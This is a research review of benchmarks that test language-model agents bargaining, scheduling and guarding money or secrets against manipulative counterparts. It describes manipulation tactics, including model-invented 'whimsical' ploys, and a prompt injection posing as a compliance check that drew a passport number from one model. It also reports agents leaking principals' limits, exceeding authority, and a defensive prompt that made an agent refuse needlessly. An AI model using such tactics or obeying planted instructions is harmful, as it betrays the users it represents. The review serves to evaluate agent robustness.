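Despite the small gains, Qwen models of this size can probably learn to handle unclear partners, since training has helped with a related weakness. Models do worse when a user supplies the details of a task over several turns than when the user gives them all at once. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to behave in the first situation as they would in the second, and the models reached 92–100% of their all-at-once performance.

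Shim and colleagues also got clear gains from training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the training data included only cooperative users, the model succeeded in 73.0% of bookings for users who sent incomplete messages. This rose to 78.4% when the data included difficult users, and to 82.3% with a larger share of incomplete messages. In both of these studies the missing details eventually arrive, so a trained model has something to recover, whereas SocialVeil's counterparts may never provide them.

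### Checks on the scores

Six people from two universities rated 120 of Qwen2.5-7B's conversations, 30 from each condition, with three raters per conversation. They picked the right label (one of the three barriers or none) 68% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing. The barriers are therefore recognisable, though the raters often disagreed about which one they were seeing.

The raters confirmed the main result. Their average score for mutual understanding was 1.71 under vagueness, compared with 3.84 without a barrier. GPT-4o, the judge, averaged 1.81 and 4.47 on the same conversations. It overstated the drop by about half a point, mostly because it gave higher scores than the raters did to the conversations without a barrier. Among the conversations with a barrier, the raters also found the least confusion under sociocultural mismatch.

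Across all 120 conversations, GPT-4o's scores correlated with the raters' at about 0.8 on both new measures. A high correlation was easier to reach because the sample mixes very clear conversations with very unclear ones, which any sensible judge would tell apart. The raters did not score goals or relationships.

The size of the effect also depends on the judge. When Xuan and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B as the judge, a much smaller model than GPT-4o, Qwen3-4B's mutual understanding score under vagueness fell only from 4.53 to 4.01. Human ratings on this measure are much closer to GPT-4o's, so Llama is probably the worse judge. The choice of judge mattered less for goal scores, which fell by 0.8 to 1.2 points under Llama and 0.9 to 1.3 under GPT-4o.

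The general finding that unclear partners lower scores is solid, but each barrier's effects also depend partly on the model playing the partner. When Qwen2.5-7B played both roles, emotional interference became the most harmful barrier for mutual understanding as well as for goals, and sociocultural mismatch barely affected the relationship (2.83, compared with 3.05 without a barrier). All three barriers still lowered goal scores by at least 1.7 points.

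### How realistic the difficult partners are

Models are not very good at imitating how difficult people can be in conversation. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) had models continue transcripts of real meetings and debates. A model judge scored the real continuations 5.7 out of 10 for collaborativeness. GPT-4.1, writing one turn at a time, scored 8.6 with a plain prompt. When the prompt asked it to include behaviors such as misunderstandings and evasive answers as often as the people in the transcript did, it scored 1.3. GPT-5.1 came closer, at 4.5, but was still less collaborative than the people.

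If GPT-4o-mini behaves similarly, SocialVeil compares an unusually smooth partner with an unusually difficult one, so its score drop would be larger than the drop between talking to a clear person and an unclear one in real life.

The barrier instructions also stay the same for the whole conversation, while a real person's mood can intensify. *Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who discuss ethically difficult situations and whose emotion rises in stages, from mild confusion through blame to a direct challenge to the chatbot. In pilot runs without this pacing, some simulated users became hostile immediately and others stayed emotionally flat. When the pacing was used, the chatbots failed more often as the emotion rose, for example by sympathising with users at the expense of ethical guidance. These users still escalate on a fixed timetable,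 whereas an adversary would watch for the remark that made the chatbot give way and then repeat it.

### No person took the tested role

Xuan and colleagues compared each model's scores with a barrier to its scores without one. They also write that a gap to "human-level resilience" remains, but they did not measure how resilient people are. The six people in the study only read and rated finished transcripts. People would surely score somewhat lower with these partners too.

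People might not even use the strategy that the repair instruction recommends. *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) reports that people following another player's building instructions rarely asked about ambiguous wording and usually acted on their best guess. A good guesser can reach the goal this way but may score poorly on a measure that rewards explicit agreement.

In *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), people worked with an AI that often failed to clarify what it meant, even when asked. When the person and the AI could not see the same view, both made fewer clarifications and corrections, and the number fell further over time. The researchers had expected people to compensate by making more.

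Simulated people are a poor substitute for real ones. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the same SOTOPIA-style scenarios with 2,000 pairs of language agents and with 290 people who each talked to an AI. In the simulations, the simulated user's personality strongly influenced the results. With real people, the AI's characteristics mattered much more, especially whether it showed its reasoning. Part of this difference may come from the sample, since only 25 of the 290 people counted as low in agreeableness, one of the two personality traits studied.

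## Agents that schedule and bargain for a user against a manipulative counterpart

Some AI products can already manage a user's calendar, and others can shop. Such an agent acts for a person, called its principal, who is worse off when it bargains badly. Its counterpart may well be another agent, acting for someone who wants the opposite.

Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents schedule meetings and buy products for a user. It runs each task with both ordinary and manipulative counterparts, so it comes close to measuring how much manipulation lowers an agent's score.

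### The two tasks

In the calendar task, the tested agent manages one day of its principal's calendar and receives a meeting request from another agent. It has a list of how much each time slot is worth to its principal, from 0 to 1. The requesting agent's list is reversed, so the best slot for one side is the worst for the other. At least three slots are free on both calendars, but the first request always clashes with something already on the principal's calendar. According to the benchmark's documentation, Microsoft's *Generating data*, the request can come from a stranger, a supplier, a client or a colleague such as the principal's boss.

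In the marketplace task, the tested agent buys a product from a seller agent. Each side has a private reservation price, and the seller's is lower, so a deal is always possible. The seller always opens with a price higher than the principal would pay, so the buyer has to bring it down.

The counterpart makes the first proposal in every task, and the two sides have at most ten rounds. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, always plays the counterpart. Microsoft Research tested four models against it: GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash itself, with a higher reasoning setting than the counterpart. Newer models have since overtaken all four.

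The two sides' preferences are opposed in these tasks, so even an ordinary counterpart wants the outcome that is worst for the principal. An adversarial counterpart wants much the same outcome but uses manipulation to get it. The drop in score therefore measures the effect of manipulation beyond that of ordinary bargaining.

### Scoring one meeting by hand

Both tasks have a score for the outcome, which is the share of the available value that the agent captured. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, a later paper from the same Microsoft group, write the calendar version as

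(*v*(*t*) − *v*min) / (*v*max − *v*min)

where *v*(*t*) is the value to the principal of the slot they booked, and *v*max and *v*min are the values of the best and worst slots free on both calendars.

Suppose three slots are free, worth 0.9 (10:00), 0.5 (14:00) and 0.3 (17:00) to the principal. A meeting at 10:00 scores 1. A meeting at 17:00 scores 0 because it is the worst slot available, even though the principal still gets some value from it. A meeting at 14:00 scores (0.5 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3), or one third.

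The marketplace score is the buyer's share of the value, as in the earlier bargaining example, except that it can't go below zero. An agent that spends more than its principal allowed therefore scores zero, the same as one that spends exactly the limit.

An agent can also get a good outcome by luck, for instance by accepting a first offer that happens to be good, so Microsoft Research added a second score called due diligence. At each decision, a simple program picks the action a competent advocate would take, such as checking the calendar before answering, opening with the user's best option, or conceding only after trying every better option. The score is the proportion of the agent's choices that match the program's. An agent with an unusual but effective style would score lower, so the score is best read as a check for carelessness.

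### Results with ordinary counterparts

The agents booked nearly every meeting and closed nearly every sale, but on poor terms. In the marketplace, all four models had average scores at or near zero, so their users paid close to the most they were willing to pay. The models did better in the calendar task, but Microsoft Research reports that their average scores were still below 0.5.

Agents did somewhat better when a defensive prompt told them to consult every available source and push for the best possible outcome. GPT-5.4 improved the most, by 0.21 in the calendar task and 0.12 in the marketplace. GPT-4.1 barely changed in either, and the other two models were in between.

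Microsoft Research then divided the tasks into four groups, counting a score of 0.5 or more as good on either measure.

| | Careless process | Careful process |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome | "Lucky" | "Robust": more than half of calendar tasks (GPT-4.1 63%, Gemini 3 Flash 90%) |
| Poor outcome | "Negligent": 95% of GPT-4.1's marketplace tasks | "Ineffective": about 90% of marketplace tasks for the other three models |

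In the marketplace, GPT-4.1 made little effort, while the other three models bargained carefully but gained almost nothing by doing so. A defensive prompt can plausibly make a careless agent more careful, but it does little for agents that are careful already.

The calendar figures are hard to reconcile with averages below 0.5. If Gemini 3 Flash scored at least 0.5 in 90% of its tasks, its average was at least 0.45, and it could stay below 0.5 only if nearly all of those scores were close to 0.5. The four-way split may come from runs with the defensive prompt, which would make the models look better.

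GPT-4.1's behaviour also varied a lot between calendar conversations. In one, it first proposed its principal's favourite slot, refused a conflicting one and held out for the second-best. In another, it began the same way but quickly gave in. In a third, it accepted the first request without checking and double-booked its principal.

### Adding manipulation

In the adversarial runs, Microsoft Research gave the counterpart one of three aims: to extract private information, to steer the agent to a worse outcome, or to get it to skip its checks. Some counterparts followed handwritten scripts for applying pressure or probing for information. Others used tactics the researchers call "whimsical", which a language model invented from Wikipedia articles.

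To generate these tactics, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents*, gave a model about 2,500 articles, many unrelated to trade, and had it draw about 12 tactics from each. They used the articles because, when asked only for manipulative tactics, the model produced standard ones that other models had learned to resist. In one tactic, drawn from an article on neural networks, a buyer claims that its wallet's algorithm "mathematically cannot increase payment beyond $3 per bean".

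In the researchers' test market for coffee beans, a seller valued each bean at $4 and a buyer at $8, and they had five turns to agree on a price. The buyer used manipulative tactics, and the researchers counted how often the seller accepted less than $4, a deal worse than walking away. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 0.2% of games, GPT-5.1 in 0.5%, and Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, in 17.1%.

When GPT-5.1 played itself without the tactics, it made no loss-making deals in 1,000 games, so its small loss rate probably comes from the manipulation. The other two models have no such baseline, and a 4-billion-parameter model may sell at a loss to honest buyers too. The count also excludes milder harm, such as a seller who settles for $4.10 but would otherwise have got $6.

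In SocialReasoning-Bench, agents could refuse to deal with a manipulative counterpart. Agents other than Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely refused in the calendar task, but did so more often in the marketplace. Microsoft Research suggests that manipulation is harder to spot in a social request. Agents may also act as if they have less right to turn down a meeting request, perhaps from the user's boss, than a sale.

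When agents did engage, the calendar scores of GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash fell substantially. In the marketplace, scores were about as low as with ordinary sellers.

These scores leave out refusals, which makes them hard to compare between models. Suppose an agent refuses the five worst of ten manipulative requestors and averages 0.6 with the rest, so its reported score is 0.6. If each refusal loses the principal a useful meeting, counting refusals as zero gives a more accurate score of 0.3. If the meetings were worthless, refusing was the best choice and the agent should get credit for it.

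### Little left to lose

Manipulation hardly changed the marketplace scores because they were already near zero, the bottom of the scale. An agent that scores 0.05 without manipulation can lose at most 0.05, however gullible it is. Because of this floor effect, the small change isn't evidence that the agents resisted manipulation. The small drop for GPT-4o-mini in TERMS-Bench, the scripted price negotiations described earlier, had the same cause.

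The marketplace scale makes the problem worse because it scores every overpayment as zero. If an adversary talked buyers with a limit of 100 into paying 110, the outcome score would not reflect the harm. Allowing negative scores would help, as would reporting how often agents exceed the limit.

A better solution is to use a task in which agents normally do well. In the version of the marketplace that Hua and colleagues adapted for training small negotiators, GPT-4.1 scored 0.80 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.99. Both scores are high enough that a manipulative seller could lower them substantially.

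GPT-4.1 scored near zero in the May version of the task. Both tests used the same model, so the difference must come from the task's setup or the seller the model faced.

### The counterpart as part of the measurement

Such a swing illustrates the main objection to using a language model as the counterpart. Using Gemini 3 Flash as the counterpart for all four models made the comparison between them fair, but their absolute scores still depend on Gemini.

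As the seller, Gemini may have been unwilling to concede whatever the buyers did, or it may have been bluffing. The results give some support to both explanations. Three models bargained carefully and still gained almost nothing, as they would against a seller that wouldn't move. But GPT-5.4 gained another 0.12 with the defensive prompt, so at least that much was available.

This is very hard to settle with a model as the seller, because nobody can write down what the model would do in every situation. Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of model-against-model tests in general, because the result mixes one party's skill with the other's unknown habits. They instead fix the counterpart's policy, the rule that determines its next move from everything that has happened so far. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) does the same in a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench.

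### A counterpart made of formulas

In TERMS-Bench, a program makes all the counterpart's decisions, and a language model only puts them into words. At the start of a negotiation, the program draws a hidden reservation price, a level of urgency and a stance (conciliatory, neutral or aggressive). It never accepts an offer worse than its reservation price. It is more likely to accept any other offer if the offer is generous, its urgency is high or the deadline is near.

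If the program makes a new offer, it moves part of the way from its last price towards its reservation price. For example, if a seller with a reservation price of 60 last asked for 90 and concedes a fifth of the distance, its next price is 90 − 0.2 × 30 = 84, plus or minus some random noise. Urgency makes the steps larger, and an aggressive stance makes them smaller.

Because the evaluators know these rules, they can compute the best score a player could attain and use it as a reference. They do this with dynamic programming, which finds the best move in every situation that could arise in the last round, then works backwards one round at a time. With Gemini 3 Flash as the seller, the best attainable score could never serve as a reference.

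Each model played the same 1,800 negotiations, a third of which had no possible deal. The table gives results for the other two thirds.

| Tested party | Possible deals closed | Share of available value | Share of reference player's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | 0.69 | 76% |
| GLM-5.1 | 95.1% | 0.69 | 77% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.2% | 0.61 | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 0.53 | 59% |
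| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 99.9% | 0.52 | 57% |
| Fixed rule (concedes 30% of the remaining distance) | 99.9% | 0.39 | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.2% | 0.19 | 22% |

In TERMS-Bench, as in SocialReasoning-Bench, closing a deal is weak evidence that the deal is good. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, a model from ByteDance, closed the most deals of any language model but took much less value than Claude Opus 4.6. However, GPT-5.4 got almost nothing in Microsoft's marketplace and 0.53 of the value in TERMS-Bench. The two tests differ in several ways, including that models in TERMS-Bench play sellers as well as buyers, but the gap is too wide to treat either number as a measure of GPT-5.4's general bargaining ability.

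The best models fell about a quarter short of the reference player, but that player knows the script's hidden information, so the models' true regret is smaller.

Zhang and colleagues also measured the shortfall in money, using 192 trading scenarios with resale values and costs. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the feasible profit, the best fixed rule missed 50% and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%. When the researchers replaced the invented price ranges with ones based on Amazon price histories, eleven models ranked in nearly the same order as before (a rank correlation of 0.90).

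However, the script responds to the tested party's prices but not its words, so it doesn't penalize an agent for announcing its own reservation price. A real adversary would use that information immediately.

### A counterpart that exploits what it hears

Liu's SovereignNegotiation-Bench does include a manipulative counterpart. In its 252 scenarios, an agent negotiates for a user, such as disputing a bill, getting a deposit back or selling a bicycle. The user sets a reservation price and a higher amount that the agent may accept without asking, and the agent has to ask before accepting anything in between. In 30% of the scenarios, the user becomes stricter during the negotiation. In 10%, no acceptable deal exists, so the agent should walk away.

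The counterpart concedes by a fixed formula up to a cap, which rises when the agent produces relevant evidence, such as a receipt, or escalates the complaint. If the agent reveals the user's limit, the counterpart offers that amount and never improves on it.

One of the better models in the test, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, made this mistake in a dispute with an internet provider. The provider had offered a credit of $140. The agent asked for $165 but said in the same message that its client needed at least $145, and it got $145.

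Liu scores agents on "faithful success", which requires an agent to reach the right outcome without breaching three duties from the law of agency. The agent must not accept terms below the principal's limit, exceed its authority, or reveal the principal's secrets. Liu scores all of this with fixed checks on the record, not a model judge.

A program written to negotiate carefully achieved faithful success in 92% of the test scenarios and captured on average 0.70 of the value between the user's limit and the best possible deal. When Liu added a single sentence in which the program revealed that limit, the share fell to zero. Two small language models that were made to reveal the limit captured about 0.3 less in negotiations where they would otherwise have kept it private and reached a deal. These losses are a worst case, because current language models often fail to exploit a counterpart's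 limit even when they know it.

The 17 language models Liu tested had faithful success rates from 6% to 75%. They revealed the limit in 2–80% of negotiations, and 48% of their agreements involved a breach of duty. Gemma-4-26B-A4B had the highest score and captured 0.32 of the value. The careful program's results show that a better player could have captured at least 0.38 more, although Liu wrote the program with some knowledge of how the scenarios were built.

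Every situation comes in seven versions, one with a cooperative counterpart and six in which the counterpart uses a different tactic, so the benchmark measures how much each tactic lowers the score. The table shows averages over the 17 models.

| Counterpart's tactic | Faithful success | Change from cooperative, in points |
|---|---|---|
| None (cooperative) | 38% | |
| Lowball offers and slow concessions | 30% | −7 |
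| Stonewalling, with a false "final offer" | 29% | −9 |
| Pretexts for getting private information | 35% | −3 |
| False urgency | 37% | 0 |
| Invented legal or policy limits | 38% | +1 |
| Instructions planted in a message (prompt injection) | 25% | −12 |

In the last four versions, the counterpart makes the same concessions as in the cooperative one, so any change comes from its words alone. Prompt injection was the most damaging. One message was disguised as an automated compliance check that required a passport number and home address, and Gemma-4-12B supplied both.

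The largest drop is 12 points, but the models already failed 62% of the time with a cooperative counterpart, so most failures didn't depend on manipulation. The average probably understates how much injection harms a capable agent, though, because of another floor effect. Four of the models succeeded in only 6–8% of scenarios overall, so their scores could barely fall.

The evidence on appeals to authority is mixed. They had no effect in Liu's test, and Huang and colleagues found that models in the coffee market resisted familiar versions. But Microsoft lists authority appeals among the tactics that worked in SocialReasoning-Bench, along with claims that others have already agreed, threats of loss and prompt injection. How convincing an authority is may depend on the setting, since a made-up company policy is easier to ignore when haggling over a refund than when it seems to come from a manager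 who wants a meeting.

Liu also tried three protections on one model, Qwen3.5-9B. A checklist of duties had no clear effect. A prompt taken from another benchmark made the agent so cautious that its deal rate fell from 59% to 26% and faithful success fell by 7 points. Code that blocked unauthorised commitments removed nearly all unauthorised agreements, but it couldn't stop the agent from giving away secrets in its messages.

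All 17 models are open and have at most 120 billion parameters, and Liu ran them with little or no reasoning before each answer. The strongest models of late 2026 would probably do much better than 75%.

Liu's scripted counterpart uses one tactic per negotiation and, unlike a language model, can't invent a new lie when the first one fails. A high score against it is therefore only weak evidence of resilience.

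### Knowing what the other side wants and not using it

In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found little evidence that careful agents get poor deals because they misread the other side. They had copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025, negotiate the sale of a car with ten terms to settle, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date. Each side had private weights for how much each term mattered. In some negotiations, one or both sides also received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities.

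Such information should be valuable. For example, a seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a premium interior, which costs the seller little, can offer it in exchange for a higher price. The table shows how well each side did over 100 negotiations per condition, on a scale where 0 means a deal no better than walking away and 1 means that side's ideal deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result | No deal |
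|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.65 | 0.45 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.67 | 0.44 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.72 | 0.40 | 22% |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.42 | 14% |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer benefited. The seller's own result fell from 0.45 to 0.40, a drop small enough to be chance, but a competent seller would have gained.

The agents had understood the information. Cosentino and colleagues read the reasoning the agents wrote before each offer and checked it against the other side's true priorities. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of informed buyers' stated beliefs were correct, and informed sellers reached that level more slowly.

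Knowing what the other side wanted mostly helped the agents make concessions, because they failed to ask for anything in return. When they moved an offer towards what they believed the other side wanted, they usually gained nothing on their own priorities in the same offer, and often did worse on them. Sellers who gave up their preferred car model or interior got about the same price as sellers who didn't.

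The researchers then required each agent to write down one thing to give and one to ask for in return before every offer. Individual offers looked more sensible, but the deals were no more efficient. Among informed agents, the share of negotiations that ended without a deal rose from 13% to 20%. The buyer would propose one reasonable trade and the seller would answer with a different one, and neither built on the other's proposal.

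Only part of this applies to SocialReasoning-Bench. Each of its tasks has a single issue to settle, on which the two sides have opposed preferences, so there are no favourable trades to miss. Conceding without getting anything back would still be harmful. Cosentino and colleagues also found that the final price of a car depended strongly on the first price anyone mentioned and only weakly on how much either side cared about price. This habit would also be harmful in Microsoft's marketplace, where the seller always names the first price and always sets it above the buyer's limit. A buyer's agent that raises its offers in response to the opening price would finish close to that limit, as the four models did.

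Stronger models may be better at using the information they have. In one part of TERMS-Bench, Zhang and colleagues told the tested models the scripted counterpart's hidden reservation price, urgency and stance. GPT-4o-mini then closed only about 2% of its gap to the reference player, so missing information was not its main problem. Claude Opus 4.7 closed the whole gap, but it closed only 1% when given just the exact probabilities of each hidden value, the most that a perfect observer could infer from the conversation.

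## Games in which one side tries to extract money or secrets

In the Adversarial Resource Extraction Game (AREG), one language model holds $100 and another tries to persuade it to hand the money over. *AREG* (Sakhawat and Sadab, 2026) reports 280 games among eight models. Every dollar the persuader gains is a dollar the holder loses, so there is no difference between a rival and an adversary in this game.

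The holder can always refuse and keep all $100, so its best possible score is the same against every persuader. Its regret is the amount it gives away.

### Roles, arbiter and ratings

The persuader's prompt describes a friendly salesperson or fundraiser who has just met someone with $100 in lottery winnings. The persuader may ask for a donation, an investment or a purchase, but may not use threats, pressure tactics or deception. The holder's prompt describes a "savvy consumer" who can spend money on something worthwhile but should prioritize keeping it. Only the holder sees how much money is left.

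A third model, the arbiter, reads each of the holder's replies and records any new handover of cash. It doesn't count promises to pay later, conditional offers or mentions of earlier gifts. The arbiter, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, was also one of the eight players. Sakhawat and Sadab checked 45 randomly chosen transcripts by hand and found no errors in its records.

An invented game shows how the rules work. In turn 1, the persuader describes a fund for a children's library, the holder asks which library it is, and the arbiter records $0. In turn 2, the persuader names a library and asks for $20. The holder agrees to give it if it can first see a receipt book, so the arbiter again records $0. In turn 3, the persuader claims to have the book, and the holder hands over $20 of its $100, leaving $80. In turn 4, the persuader asks for a little more, and the holder raises its total gift to $30. The arbiter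 records only the extra $10, leaving $70. In turn 5, the holder replies that $30 is enough, and it keeps declining until the game ends after turn 10. The persuader has taken a share *S* = (100 − 70)/100 = 0.3.

This result changes two ratings, which work like Elo ratings in chess. A persuader with rating *C* should take, on average, a share

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^((*V* − *C*)/400))

from a holder with rating *V*. After the game, the persuader's rating changes by 24(*S* − *E*). Sakhawat, Sadab and Fahim (2026), in *AREG*, the slides for a workshop talk, apply the same rule to the holder with 1 − *S* as its result, so the holder's rating moves by the same amount in the opposite direction. Every model starts at 1,500 in both roles. If both players in the example are still at 1,500, *E* is 0.5, and the persuader loses 4.8 points even though it took $30.

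Each model played every other model five times in each role, which makes 35 games as persuader and 35 as holder.

| Model | Persuasion rating | Resistance rating | Average share lost as holder | Games with nothing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1392 | 1694 | 4.1% | 65.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1390 | 1646 | 13.1% | 42.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1415 | 1644 | 14.2% | 45.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1405 | 1620 | 18.6% | 28.6% |
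| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1428 | 1609 | 18.2% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1393 | 1600 | 21.5% | 11.4% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 1354 | 1550 | 33.7% | 8.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 1357 | 1502 | 37.1% | 5.7% |

All eight models are rated higher for resistance than for persuasion, by 216 points on average. This gap mostly reflects how little persuaders took, only about $20 a game, though Sakhawat and Sadab call it a systematic defensive advantage. The rating formula lowers persuaders' ratings and raises holders' ratings whenever persuaders take less than half the money on average. The holders' instructions to keep the money and the arbiter's strict rules both make it more likely that persuaders will take less than half.

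### The weak link between persuading and resisting

The persuasion and resistance ratings have a rank correlation of only 0.33. DeepSeek V3.2 was the best persuader but ranked fifth in resistance, and GPT-5.2 was the best at resisting but ranked about fifth in persuasion.

But with only eight models, a correlation of 0.33 is compatible with anything from a moderate negative link to a strong positive one. The linear correlation between the same ratings is 0.63, largely because Qwen3 Next and Mixtral did poorly in both roles.

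*Receiver Decides Agent-to-Agent Negotiations* (Sadab, Hasnain and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a larger tournament with slightly different prompts. Across 1,049 games among 15 agents, the correlation between win rates as persuader and as holder was 0.14. Claude Opus 4.6 took the fourth-largest share as a persuader (24.6%) but gave away 30.2% as a holder, more than ten of the other agents did. Fifteen agents are too few to rule out a moderate link, but a strong one now looks unlikely.

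Sadab and colleagues also trained one model, Qwen3-8B, on 8,000 dialogues in which it always played the persuader. The model became much worse at resisting persuasion. As a holder, it gave away 12.4% of its money before the training and 83.5% after. Its own persuasion barely improved, from taking about 18% of other holders' money (excluding 35 games lost to a technical failure) to taking 19.8%. These results come from a single model and a single training recipe.

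A single ranking of social ability would hide such a collapse. In AREG, Grok 4.1 Fast and DeepSeek V3.2 have almost the same average of their two ratings (1,518 and 1,518.5), but DeepSeek gave something away in 80% of its games as holder, compared with 57% for Grok. A user choosing an agent to look after a budget needs to compare these rates.

The holder's identity also mattered far more than the persuader's in the larger tournament, accounting for 47% of the variance in the amount transferred, compared with 2%. Without the three firmest holders and the two models the researchers had trained to persuade, the figures were 22% and 4%. It made no meaningful difference whether the appeal concerned a group or one named person. The persuaders all followed similar prompts, though, and persuaders trained by reinforcement learning might account for much more of the variance.

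### Small requests

In AREG, persuaders who obtained three or more payments took 61.4% of the money on average, while those who obtained only one took 22.2%. Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that asking in small steps is 2.8 times as effective as asking once.

The data don't support that conclusion. The researchers didn't assign persuaders to ask in small steps or in one go, but sorted the games afterwards by how many payments the holder had made. Across the 280 games, holders made 275 payments averaging $20. Three payments of that size come to 60% of the money and one comes to 20%, so the number of payments explains almost the whole difference. A persuader who asked for small sums ten times and got nothing would not appear in the successful group.

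In the larger tournament, holders whose first gift was $5 or less went on to give everything in 4% of games, compared with 80% when the first gift was between $25 and $50. This is some evidence against the idea that a small first gift leads to large ones. Holders who start with a small gift seem to be firmer, although this too is only a correlation.

Payments tended to come early. In AREG, 57.5% of them came in the first three turns, and from turn 6 onwards the chance of a payment in any one turn was 3.6%. But 51 of the 275 payments came in those later turns, so a test that stopped after five turns would have missed nearly a fifth of them.

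### Asking for proof

Sakhawat and Sadab also counted certain kinds of wording in all 280 games and compared the counts with how much money the holder kept. Requests for verification, such as asking to see credentials, correlated most strongly with keeping money (0.377). Delaying correlated more weakly (0.182). Explicit refusals such as "no" or "I will not" were weakly correlated with keeping less (−0.135), as was mentioning one's budget (−0.156).

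Their explanation is that a flat refusal invites another argument, while a request for proof stalls the conversation until the persuader provides some. That is plausible, but the causation could also run the other way. A holder who has already given $40 has had more chances to say "no, that's enough" than one whose persuader gave up early. The counts also pool all eight models, and the models that ask for proof may be firmer for other reasons.

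Asking for proof is also unusually safe in this game. The persuader can only send text, so it can never provide a credential that the holder could check, and the arbiter counts a conditional offer ("if you prove it") as zero. The holder can therefore refuse politely and indefinitely by asking for proof. Outside the game, a fraudster might respond with a forged certificate, or an honest charity with a real one.

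Sadab and colleagues found that, across their 15 holders, those that refused the opening request more often lost less overall (a rank correlation of −0.73). This need not contradict the earlier result, because they count any first reply that commits no money as a refusal. Their persuasion-trained Qwen3-8B, for example, conceded in 71% of its opening turns and refused in the other 29%. A holder who asks for credentials and gives nothing would therefore count as refusing. Both results fit the advice to hand over nothing at the start, but neither shows whether it is better to refuse outright or to ask for proof.

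### Holding a secret

In the Adversarial Information Deduction Game (AIDG), one side tries to extract information instead of money. In *AIDG* (Sakhawat, Sadab and Shahriar, 2026), six models played 439 games in two formats, and the side holding the information won 86.6% of them.

The first format, with 289 games, is a free conversation of up to ten turns. The holder knows one fact, such as "The alarm code ends with 42", and must not reveal or confirm it. The holder may be vague or change the subject but may not lie. In about half the games, the seeker already knows the fact and only has to get the holder to confirm it. In the rest, the seeker starts with no information.

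| Seeker's starting point | Games | Seeker won |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact and seeks confirmation | 146 | 21.9% |
| Knows nothing | 143 | 3.5% |

Sakhawat and colleagues describe confirmation as 7.75 times as effective, but that is an odds ratio, and the success rate was about six times as high. The 3.5% is also weak evidence of skilful defence, because the secrets were unrelated facts (a coffee cup is empty, a chair is broken) that a seeker would be very unlikely to think of asking about.

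The researchers hypothesize that holders leak because models have learned to cooperate in conversation. When a seeker presents a guess as plausible or partly right, the holder has to protect the fact while still engaging with the guess, and it tends to go along with it. The researchers call this "cooperative-prior leakage" in the abstract of a revised version, *AIDG* (2026). They did not test the hypothesis by making some holders less cooperative.

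The rules may explain part of the leakage. The arbiter can record a leak when a holder fails to reject a statement that implies the secret. But if the statement is true, rejecting it would be a lie, which the holder's instructions forbid. Only a seeker who knows the secret can reliably put the holder in this position. A person bound by the same rules would also struggle, and might do best by declining to discuss the subject.

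The second format is a version of Twenty Questions, played 150 times. The seeker has 15 questions to identify one of 100 objects, and the holder may answer only "yes", "no" or "maybe". Holders won 85.3% of these games, but nearly half of those wins came because the seeker broke the rule against guessing an object directly. In games where the seeker followed the rules, holders won 75%.

The six models' resistance ratings differ by 50 to 60 points within each format, but the order of the models in Twenty Questions is the exact reverse of their order in free conversation. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, was the best holder in free conversation and the worst in Twenty Questions. Averaging the two formats hides these differences, even though resistance has its own score. The averages differ by only a few points, so Sakhawat and colleagues' report that the models are almost equally good at defence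 is misleading. Free conversation is the better guide to resistance, because a holder in Twenty Questions must answer truthfully with one of three words and has little room for skill.

### A holder that refuses everything

A script that answered every request with "No, thank you" would lose nothing in AREG and have zero regret. By the rating formula, its rating after 35 games would be roughly 1,720, a little above GPT-5.2's. In Twenty Questions, a script that always answered "maybe" would leave the seeker with about a 1% chance of guessing the object. It would break the instruction to answer truthfully, but it would not lose the game for doing so.

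Sadab and colleagues came close to building such a holder. They trained Qwen3-4B on 842 replies from two Grok models, taken from games in which the holder had lost nothing. Training cut the share of money the model gave away from 94.8% to 1.0%, and the trained model kept its full $100 in 98% of games. They did not test whether it would still give to a cause that deserved the money.

AREG can't test this either, because every persuader wants the money for an invented cause. Giving is therefore never right, and the game can't distinguish good judgement from stubbornness. Adding honest fundraisers with evidence the holder could check would test selective robustness, since a good holder would give to some of the honest fundraisers and to none of the persuaders with invented causes.

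How much a holder gives also depends on its instructions. In Inspect's *Make Me Pay*, a version of an earlier $100 game from OpenAI, the experimenter can choose a "guarded" holder, told never to give money, or a "generous" one, told to give it away as soon as possible. Four models played as holders in both AREG and the larger tournament, and all four lost less in the tournament, where the prompt told them to keep "as much money as possible". DeepSeek V3.2 lost 18.2% in AREG and 1.9% in the tournament. The models also faced different opponents, but a model's resistance in one of these games is clearly not a fixed trait.

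In other games, concealing everything is a poor strategy. *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?* (2025) uses The Chameleon, a party game in which every player except one, the chameleon, knows a secret word. The players who know the word must give clues that prove this to each other without giving the word away to the chameleon. A player who reveals nothing looks like the chameleon, but the language models revealed too much.

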